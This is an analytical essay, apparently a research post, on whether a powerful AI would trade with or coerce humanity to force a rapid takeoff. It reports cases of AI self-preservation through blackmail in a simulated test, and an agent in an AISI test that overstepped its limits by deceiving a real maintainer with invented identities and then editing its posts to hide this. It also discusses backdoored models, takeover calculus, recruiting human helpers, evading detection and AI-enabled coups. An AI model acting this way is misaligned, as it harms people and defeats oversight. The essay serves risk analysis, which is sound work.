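Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also impatient. That is mildly reassuring about extinction but much less so about coercion, because skimming and taxing both take things by force. Thompson says the same logic applies to slavery, where an owner keeps workers healthy because healthy workers produce more. The AI trades only when people can punish it or can withhold goods that don't exist yet. An AI that taxed humanity could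 also spend the revenue on a takeoff that nobody had voted for.

### What the AI would be risking

Unlike Thompson's AI, which knows whether a theft will succeed, a real AI would have to guess. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what it would have to weigh. He assumes an AI that makes and carries out plans, cares about outcomes in the world, and looks far enough ahead to count the benefits of a takeover. It compares its best plan for taking over with its best peaceful plan. Its choice depends on how much it values the world it would control, how likely it is to win, how bad failure would be, and how good the peaceful plan is. It also depends on the AI's inhibitions, meaning how much it dislikes the lying or killing it would have to do.

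Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If its peaceful plan is worth 90, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of winning is above 90 percent. If the peaceful plan is worth 10, any chance above 10 percent is enough. Now suppose an inhibition lowers the value of winning to 80. An AI whose peaceful plan is worth 90 will never attempt a takeover, because even certain success would be worth less than the plan. An AI whose peaceful plan is worth 10 will still attempt one if its chance of winning is above 12.5 percent.

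Carlsmith says the framework also covers lesser grabs for power, so it can be applied to forcing a takeoff. Here the AI's peaceful option might be quite good, because a slow takeoff may give it most of what it wants a few years later. Coercion would then only save it time. An AI that expects to be around for a slow takeoff therefore has much less reason to use force than one that doesn't.

Classic arguments such as Bostrom's leave out most of this weighing because they assume that an AI could take over easily and by many routes. In one of his examples, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. That makes sense only if taking over carries almost no risk. If the attempt carried even a 1 percent chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, it would do better to leave the world alone. The number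 of routes matters too. If there are many, an AI that refuses to kill can look for a plan that involves no killing, or one that doesn't meet its own definition of killing. If there are only a few, and all of them require deceiving people, a trained aversion to deception might block them all.

Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith, argued that an AI could sell its services and lawfully buy a huge number of paperclips. War is wasteful and risky, and other AIs would have reasons to resist an aggressor. Barnett added that people already live among others who don't share their values, mostly without anyone trying to subjugate them. That is true between rough equals, but the Aztecs' experience suggests it is less true when one side is much stronger. Another commenter thought a misaligned AI would see almost no value in peace, because its goals would have almost nothing in common with ours and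 it wouldn't trust people to share the future with it.

Barnett also argues that as a takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise can shrink. Suppose that an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100, that a war would destroy 10, and that the AI would win it with 90 percent probability. The AI can expect 81 from fighting and people can expect 9, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI between 81 and 91. If the AI were sure to win and the war would destroy nothing, it would gain nothing by fighting instead of accepting people's surrender. But in either case people would agree because they expected to lose a war, so the deal would be coercion even without any fighting.

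### Whether most goals favour power

The classic arguments rest on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to prove as much of this claim as possible while assuming very little about the AI's goals. He models an AI that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own standards, and he draws those standards at random, favouring no outcome in advance. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about.

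The AI is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second would, and more. If an option expands what it can do in every way, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the AI will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every such choice and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. For example, an AI facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between ruling out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely, and raising the chance of any one to a half, which leaves the rest at a sixth each. An easily pleased AI, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first option because its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. A demanding AI, which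 values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the second because its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

Coercion and trade usually each have some advantage over the other. Coercion may get the factories built sooner, but it makes enemies and ends the AI's dealings with people who would have cooperated. Tarsney's theorem therefore can't determine which one an AI with unknown goals would choose. His results are more informative about an AI with a good chance at near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An AI with nearly any goal would want that power, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks the results may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing powers.

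Tarsney also doesn't show that an AI would want power over people. In his example, the members of a group ordering pizza are so deferential that any of them could get any topping, so everyone has absolute power at once. But people who want to slow a takeoff won't defer to an AI that wants to speed it up, so they and the AI would be at least partly competing for power. Developers also don't pick an AI's goals at random, and their training may or may not produce an AI that dislikes seizing power. Still, Tarsney points out that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

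### Giving the AI something to lose

If an AI's choice between trade and coercion depends on how well it could do peacefully, people could try to improve its peaceful options. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes doing this by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, even though they also have their own goals.

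Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals match the owner's by only 40 percent, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals match by 80 percent, and the police and courts will back the owner. Threatening a misaligned AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

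Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary deals that a court can enforce, such as a vaccine in return for computing time, to discourage an attack. If each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

However, this makes peace possible but not certain. Attacking is still the best response to a side that is about to attack, as in the example of Arden and Borea. If a long run of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better than attacking only if the other side is less than 50 percent likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by giving everyone the same expectation of what the others will do.

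They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the idea more plausible, but the groups needed each other in ways a superintelligence might not need people.

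### Why the bargain might not last

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to sell. They think comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable for a long time, even if AIs become better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour gives up $500 by doing them, so she gains by paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long. An AI that is short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for something else. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein say its incentive would be to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

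This argument is particularly hard to sustain for a rapid takeoff. An industrial explosion replaces human workers with robots, so an AI that paid people to start one would be paying them to make their own labor unnecessary. The model also works only if neither side knows when trade will end. If the AI expects its robots to be ready in two years, it can plan to attack then. People who foresee this have a reason to attack earlier, which gives the AI a reason to attack earlier still.

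The AI may also expect its developers to replace or retrain it before the deals pay off. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed. But if the AI thinks it has more than a 0.06 percent chance of being replaced between one deal and the next, its expected earnings from trade never reach 5,000, however many deals it is offered. With one deal a day, that is about a 20 percent chance of replacement per year. The AI would tolerate a higher risk if the deals were larger, but AI companies now replace their leading models within months. Thompson's patient autocrat has the same problem. In the numerical example above, an AI with a 60 percent chance of being replaced each round has a discount factor of at most 0.4, so it steals everything.

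Legal rights could reassure the AI by making it harder to delete, but they would also make it harder for a majority to slow the takeoff. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining an AI as an attack. A government that switched off AIs to carry out voters' wishes would therefore count as attacking them, and an AI that expected this might attack first.

Promises are especially hard to keep when one side is growing stronger. In the example of the war over resources worth 100, suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning this year and a 90 percent chance next year. People can expect 63 if they fight now. If they wait, the AI can demand a deal next year that leaves them at most 19. It could promise them 63 to keep the peace, but next year it would have little reason to honour the promise. Small deals limit how much either side must take on trust at once, but the balance of power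 still shifts from one deal to the next. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, though an AI that wants a rapid takeoff may want those rights most.

### Buying a takeoff

Even if everyone keeps their deals, the majority may not get the slow progress it wants. A contract needs the consent of only the people who sign it, but a takeoff affects everyone. Suppose that 10 million people would each pay $100, or $1 billion in total, to keep a huge robot factory out of their country. The AI needs the approval of only one county with 50,000 residents, so it offers each of them $2,000. They accept, and the AI gets its factory for $100 million, a tenth of what those 10 million people would have paid to prevent it.

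In principle the other residents could outbid the AI. Thompson suggests something similar for an AI whose work harms people as a side effect, and argues that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay it to stop. But collecting $100 each from millions of people is hard when everyone would rather let the others pay. An AI that already had everything it needed also might not want their money.

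Outlawing the factory would be more practical than a bidding war. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it as they deter companies. The AI could respond to such a law by paying for lobbyists or taking its business to a lagging state. One of Barnett's critics imagined AIs bribing politicians to legalise the heat from self-replicating factories, which then boil the oceans. Barnett replied that this would be violent and unlawful, but conceded that his argument didn't address people voluntarily handing control to AIs over time. An AI that never bribed or threatened anyone could still buy what it needed for a takeoff from willing sellers, unless the majority had already made those sales illegal.

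## Whether people would help, and who would be in charge

An AI can buy and run a factory only if people agree to build it, sell it and keep the power on. Until robots can do all of that work, an AI pursuing a rapid takeoff depends on people, whether it trades with them, threatens them or fights them. In 2012, XiXiDu doubted that an AI could get this help unnoticed. Researchers have since measured how well AI persuades people, and in 2026 an AI agent tried to trick real people without being told to.

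People might help for five reasons, and one person can have several of them.

| Helper | What they think is happening | What would make them stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | They are doing ordinary work for an ordinary client | Finding out the truth |
| Paid | They are doing a job, perhaps a shady one | A risk that the money doesn't cover |
| Threatened | Someone will hurt or expose them if they refuse | Protection from the threat |
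| Convinced | The AI or its plan deserves support | A change of mind |
| Using the AI | The AI is getting them what they want | Deciding that it has become too dangerous |

Deceived helpers are probably the easiest to find, but they can only do things that look innocent. A minister who believes the AI works for him can do far more, because his orders are legal and other people carry them out.

### Strangers

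A person can take part in something terrible without agreeing to it. In February 2017 two women poisoned Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. They said men had hired them for what they believed was a prank show, and Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges. If the women were telling the truth, the men only had to persuade them to play a prank.

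AI makes such deceptions easier to stage. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

AI agents have also given people work. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get a person's help. With some assistance from the researchers, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices. The shop lost money, but people from the testing company Andon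 Labs filled the shelves when Claude asked them to.

Getting a stranger to commit a crime for money is harder, though people have done it online. In March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. One of them, Dylan Earl, had taken the job from Russia's Wagner Group through Telegram messages that an AI could have written. But the police caught the group and a court sent Earl to prison for 17 years, so an AI that relied on amateurs would have to keep replacing them.

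Someone the AI approached might also report it to the police. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of the people it approaches agree to commit a crime and 5 percent report it. Its chance of getting one recruit before the first report is 1 in 6, and its chance of getting five is (1/6)⁵, or about 1 in 7,800. If it becomes twice as persuasive, so that 2 percent agree, its chance of getting five is still about 0.2 percent. But if it approaches only people it has studied carefully, and 20 percent agree and 1 percent report it, its chance of getting five recruits before the first report is about 78 percent.

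An AI that can read stolen messages may gain more from choosing the right people to approach than from speaking persuasively. It could also survive some reports to the police, since they might spend months looking for a human fraudster.

Threats are riskier for the AI than bribes or lies because the victim learns that an enemy exists. In a simulated company that Anthropic set up in 2025, several leading models blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to switch them off. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs. Nobody knows whether the blackmail would have worked on a real person. A real victim who gave in would probably resent it, and might help the police as soon as the police offered protection.

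### The software maintainer who refused

The best-documented attempt by an AI to manipulate a real person occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which Christiano has used as an example. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

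In the most serious case, an agent researched the people who maintained a public software project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

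Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The institute can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real. These conditions make the incident weak evidence of how often AI agents would behave like this elsewhere, but better evidence of the methods they might use. The AI needed social pressure, so it made up people to apply it, which is easier and safer than recruiting real ones. The attempt failed because one person was careful, and the institute thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several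 cases.

### Changing minds

An AI might also win people over by argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of it, and then rate their agreement again. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, raised their agreement by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

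The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Instructing a model to do this made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than a point. Training for persuasion also helped, and made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

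Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, so 10,000 times as much would add only about 6 points if the trend held. A superintelligence would differ from these models in more than size and might find methods that nobody has tested. Still, the trend is little evidence that AI will soon be able to talk anyone into anything.

Shulman suggested treating the best human politicians as a lower limit on what an AI could do. Newer experiments come close to testing this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted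 people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they were still less persuasive than it was.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered little, because people could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

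In written conversations with strangers, AI has already outperformed some very good human persuaders. That is a narrower achievement than Lyndon Johnson's. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced politicians and negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that relationships can make persuasion more effective. A governor deciding on a power plant would also have advisers, opponents and several weeks to check the claims. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

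All of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 people use it for a month, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved a comparison group by 0.36. Measured as support in a hypothetical vote, the shift was about 1 percentage point for the secret campaign and 21 for the open conversation.

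The secret campaign did poorly partly because people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to make its case. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its targets never saw an argument. But those who saw more arguments weren't noticeably more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

These results suggest that an AI would have difficulty quietly talking a majority out of wanting to go slowly. If an open conversation shifts support by 21 points but only 5 percent of voters have one, the overall shift is about 1 point, the same as in the secret campaign. But Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. An AI that also chose what people read, or that people consulted for hours a day, would have more opportunities to persuade them.

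### From an opinion to a crime

A person can move 12 points on a survey scale without giving anything up. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, that tested whether an AI could get people to act. The AI tried to get participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

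The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it got. Presenting facts was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signing mainly among those who already did.

That last result matters a lot for human proxies. An AI that needs a few hundred helpers can look for people who already want a rapid takeoff, or who hate their government, and get them to act, rather than trying to convert its opponents. Aldrich Ames, one of the most damaging traitors in CIA history, was in debt in 1985 when he approached the Soviet embassy in Washington himself and asked for $50,000. An AI that was known to pay might attract some of its best helpers in the same way.

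Signing a petition is still a much smaller step than betraying an employer. Even for ordinary behaviour, changing people's intentions changes their actions by less. When the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in 2006, they found that interventions which changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.36. People asked to commit a crime would also have to overcome their fear of prison and, for most people, their conscience.

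Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s are closer to the case of an AI telling someone to do harm. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 people followed an experimenter's orders to the end, giving another person what appeared to be extremely dangerous electric shocks. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end, and some lied to him about which shocks they were giving. Critics doubt that all the participants believed the shocks were real. But if distance weakens authority this much, an AI with no body has a real handicap, at least until people get used to taking orders from AIs.

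An AI that wants a takeoff may not need anyone to commit a crime. An engineer who approves a larger training run breaks no law, and some of the people who build AI already favour handing control to it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks more of the important people in the industry hold this view than most of us realise, although this is a commentator's impression rather than a count. If he is right, the AI's most useful supporters may already work at AI companies, where they would see helping it as their job.

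### When the helper is a leader

Leaders who use an AI for their own ends bring whole institutions with them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about such leaders, mainly the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. Here the human is the principal, whose aims the AI serves. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. It argues that such AI would make coups easier in three ways, even in established democracies.

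Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is loyal only to them, even if they didn't start out plotting to do so. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it put his orders first. Officials resign in protest, and AI replaces them.

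Developers could also build AI with secret loyalties. A chief executive whose AI workers already obey him could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help design its successors and could pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems. No other person would have to know. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can hide a purpose of this kind. They trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for, whereas a secret loyalty in an army's robots would have to get through many different tests by people who didn't know what to look for.

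Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Forethought estimates that a leading company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of it by 2030. Whoever controlled them would have better strategic advice than any government, and could use the copies to hack existing military robots or design new weapons without engineers who might blow the whistle. Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse, since the AI could help a chief executive hide a secret loyalty or advise a president on getting loyal systems into the army.

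Any of these leaders could force a rapid takeoff on a majority that had voted against it. They might do so just to stay ahead of rivals, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

### The people who could refuse

At present, leaders who want to defy a majority need thousands of people to cooperate. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway, some by climbing the fence, and voted 190 to 0 to lift the decree. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the lifting of the decree to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

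Robots wouldn't work half-heartedly unless someone designed them to. Forethought adds that strikes and civil disobedience could also fail if AI can do the strikers' jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar loss of leverage without a coup. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, makes the point about American presidents, whose earlier gains in power were still constrained by human limitations.

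Secrecy also becomes easier. If 200 people must know about a plot and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people need to know, that chance rises to about 82 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they often don't, but smaller plots are still easier to keep secret.

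However, automation could also make this check stronger. Human officers differ, so a president who wants to do something illegal can dismiss the ones who refuse and promote others. Copies of one AI model would mostly make the same choice, so if its developers had successfully trained it to refuse unlawful orders, the president couldn't get around a refusal by switching to another copy. Forethought expects a good deal of pressure to build military AI that follows the law, and recommends that governments buy it from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. The check that soldiers now provide would then depend on how a few people choose to train the AI, and they could later retrain it much faster than a president could change the minds of a whole army.

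### How likely a small group is to win

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Heads of government play a part in most of that risk. In the scenarios nonplus considers most likely, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a top AI company.

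Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 percent. The estimate is low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and be able to block it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) is less sure that a government could keep up.

Both figures are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on developers solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. They don't cover AI takeover. Someone who thought superintelligence had an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 percent chance of being solved if it did, would multiply 23 percent by 0.8 and 0.5 and get about 9 percent. Cases in which alignment fails would need a separate estimate.

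The ranges are wide, and nonplus describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The numbers are about who ends up in control, not how fast AI develops, and a few people might take control after a takeoff that most people had welcomed. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the totals, and it suggests that someone who wants to protect a majority should watch presidents at least as closely as companies.

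### Who is using whom

Suppose a president's AI advises him to approve a huge programme of robot factories, and he does so against the wishes of most voters. He might be using the AI to gain power, or the AI might be using him to get the factories. The *New 80k problem profile* on extreme power concentration mentions in its footnotes the complaint that most takeovers will involve power-seeking by both humans and AI, so the two cases will be hard to tell apart at the time.

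People have made this kind of mistake about other people. When Commodore Matthew Perry negotiated a treaty with Japan in 1854, he mistook the shogun's officials for the emperor's representatives. The shogun's predecessors had ruled in the emperor's name for more than two centuries.

An observer could test the AI's loyalty by looking for occasions when it and the leader appear to want different things. For example, the leader might order the AI to close one of its data centres. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a loyal AI would obey 95 percent of the time, and that a disloyal one would obey 80 percent of the time because it would lose little by obeying and would keep the leader's trust. An observer who began with even odds should be 80 percent sure that the AI was disloyal if it refused, but only 54 percent sure that it was loyal if it obeyed.

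A better test is to give an order that would ruin a disloyal AI's plans, such as handing all of its work to a rival company's model and shutting down for good. If a disloyal AI would obey that order only 30 percent of the time, obedience should make the observer about 76 percent sure that the AI is loyal. But leaders have little reason to run such tests, because they would lose an adviser they rely on. The AI could also argue against the test, and a loyal AI might make the same argument if it believed the rival's model was dangerous.

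Other signs are easier to collect, though none is conclusive. It would be worrying if the president got all his information through the AI and had dismissed the people who could check it, or if his decisions kept giving the AI more chips, electricity and authority even when they hurt him politically. But a president in an arms race might make those decisions for his own reasons. A third possibility is that the AI is secretly loyal to the head of the company that built it, and both the president and the public are wrong about who is in charge.

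The answer can also change over time. Forethought considers people who attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to obey them. The coup might well succeed at first, and the AI would then seize power from the coup's leaders. They would have believed throughout that they were using the AI, but they belong in the table's first row, among the deceived.

### Whether a majority would fare differently

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a post that introduced Forethought's study, describes AI takeover and AI-enabled coups as very similar threats and adds that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. The 80,000 Hours profile notes a related complaint that it hardly matters who is in charge, because most of the future's value is lost either way.

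Whether a misaligned AI or a dictator is in charge could matter quite a lot to a majority that wants to go slowly. A misaligned AI that forces a takeoff wants the takeoff, or something that depends on it. A dictator mainly wants to stay in power, and may come to see faster AI as a threat to that. Once he had no serious rivals, he might slow development to a pace that most people would have chosen. He also needs food, clean air and a habitable climate, which an AI doesn't, so he has reason to stop an industrial explosion before it makes the country unlivable.

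These advantages depend on the dictator staying in control of his AI and having no strong competitor abroad. Most people also couldn't count on outliving him, as subjects of past dictators often have. Forethought warns that a coup leader could use AI to stay in power indefinitely and keep pursuing the same goals.

A small group might not even have to cancel elections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described a future United States in which people keep voting and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Most people go along because they are getting rich. Qureshi, who conducted the interview, reports that Hadshar would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, so that no branch could outmatch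 the others.

If those oligarchs wanted a rapid takeoff, polls might well show that most people no longer objected to it. But the people who benefited from the takeoff would have done much to shape that opinion.

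## How far economic pressure can move a state

There are four kinds of economic leverage over a state, and only some are coercive. For example, a president who approves an AI's robot factories to keep up with a rival gives in to pressure without being threatened.

| Leverage | Example | Is it coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Money that buys help | An AI pays contractors, lobbyists or a county council | No, although a bribe is a crime |
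| Withdrawing a service | An AI that schedules hospitals will stop unless the government signs a permit | Usually, if the state had good reason to rely on the service |
| A growing share of output | A government drops a tax because AI firms provide a quarter of its revenue | No, unless the firms threaten to leave or shut down |
| A rival's growth | A country lifts its limits on AI because its neighbour is getting rich | No, unless the neighbour uses its new strength to make threats |

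An AI can buy from a state only what someone there has the authority to sell. Withdrawing a service can have a greater effect. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a worst case in which a few firms supply much of the world's cognitive work. They could cut a country off, which would be like a national strike, or quietly give a disfavoured customer a worse version of the AI. A business that had dismissed its staff and reorganised around one supplier would also have trouble refusing a price rise. Raising prices is ordinary commerce, even when it hurts the customer, but it is coercion to threaten to cut off hospitals until parliament repeals a law.

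The strength of such a threat depends mainly on how long the state would need to replace the service. Suppose losing the service costs a country $1 billion a week, and its government would pay $10 billion to avoid signing the permit. The government should give in if a replacement would take more than ten weeks. If it has a backup it can start in two weeks, refusing costs only $2 billion. It should also hold out longer if it expects more demands to follow.

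Whoever controls a large share of a country's output can influence its government before making any demand. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after business because they need the jobs and investment it provides. Carvalho expects AI firms to gain an extra advantage if their products replace workers. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits, so the government would have to reach a deal with the firms over new taxes, and the firms would gain a say in how it spent the money.

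A rival's growth may be the hardest pressure to resist. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman imagines the United States blocking an industrial explosion while the United Arab Emirates allows one and multiplies its income a hundredfold. He expects stricter countries to loosen their rules when they see this. The Emirates would have threatened nobody, and Americans would be no poorer than before. But if most Americans wanted the whole world to go slowly, they would not get their way, and they might also fear what the Emirates could do with its wealth.

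One weak point in Shulman's example is that a country needs chips to become a haven. American companies design most advanced chips, and the United States already restricts their export. If the countries holding back also control the chip supply, they can keep a haven small until it can make its own. The pressure on them is much stronger when the rival is China, which already has a chip industry.

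### What sanctions have achieved

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 episodes of economic sanctions from 1914 to 2000. Some episodes had several targets or goals, so they made 204 judgements in all, and they found at least partial success in 70, or 34 percent. Sanctions worked about half the time when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 percent of the time when the goal was to weaken a country's military or force some other major change of policy.

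These figures rest on a generous definition of success. Hufbauer and colleagues gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal was enough. Hufbauer called these "tolerant standards" in an essay for Cato Unbound.

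Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition had counted as successes. He concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the 40. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, 6 weren't economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases.

Much of the gap arises because Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, often alongside diplomacy or troops, while Pape asks whether sanctions can work alone. Pape's question is the better guide to an AI that has no army and no armed ally. But he leaves out trade disputes, where he accepts that economic pressure is routine. An AI that wanted a single permit or a lower tax would be in a dispute more like those, and its chances would be better than 4 percent. Abandoning a policy of going slowly would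 be a much bigger concession for a state to make.

Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, review the later research and present a database of 1,547 cases since 1950. They find that around a quarter of imposed sanctions succeed, but that the success rate is over half when threats are included. A target that would give in under sanctions has good reason to give in beforehand, so governments end up imposing sanctions mostly on stubborn targets. Canada was an easier target in June 2025, when it was about to collect a new tax from large technology companies, most of them American. President Trump broke off trade talks, and two days later Canada dropped the tax.

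States that refuse to give in to sanctions find ways to adapt. China and India bought 26 percent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 percent in early 2023, after European buyers had largely withdrawn. Iran responded to trade sanctions by growing more of its own food, and output in some farm sectors rose by up to 30 percent. Pape adds that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for a policy they see as their country's own, and that unpopular rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents. Felbermayr and colleagues find that economists and political scientists now largely agree that sanctions can do a lot of economic damage without changing what a government does.

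### An AI in the sender's place

An AI with no territory or legal standing would lack most of what makes sanctions work. When the United States sanctions a country, it can also punish outsiders who keep trading with that country. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for handling sanctioned countries' payments. Such an AI could stop its own work, but it couldn't fine a bank or order a competitor to stop selling.

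In the sanctions episodes that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the median sender's economy was nearly 105 times the size of the target's. But they found that the exact ratio made little difference and the damage to the target mattered more. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national income, against 1.6 percent for failures. A small supplier could do that much damage if nobody else could provide what it sold.

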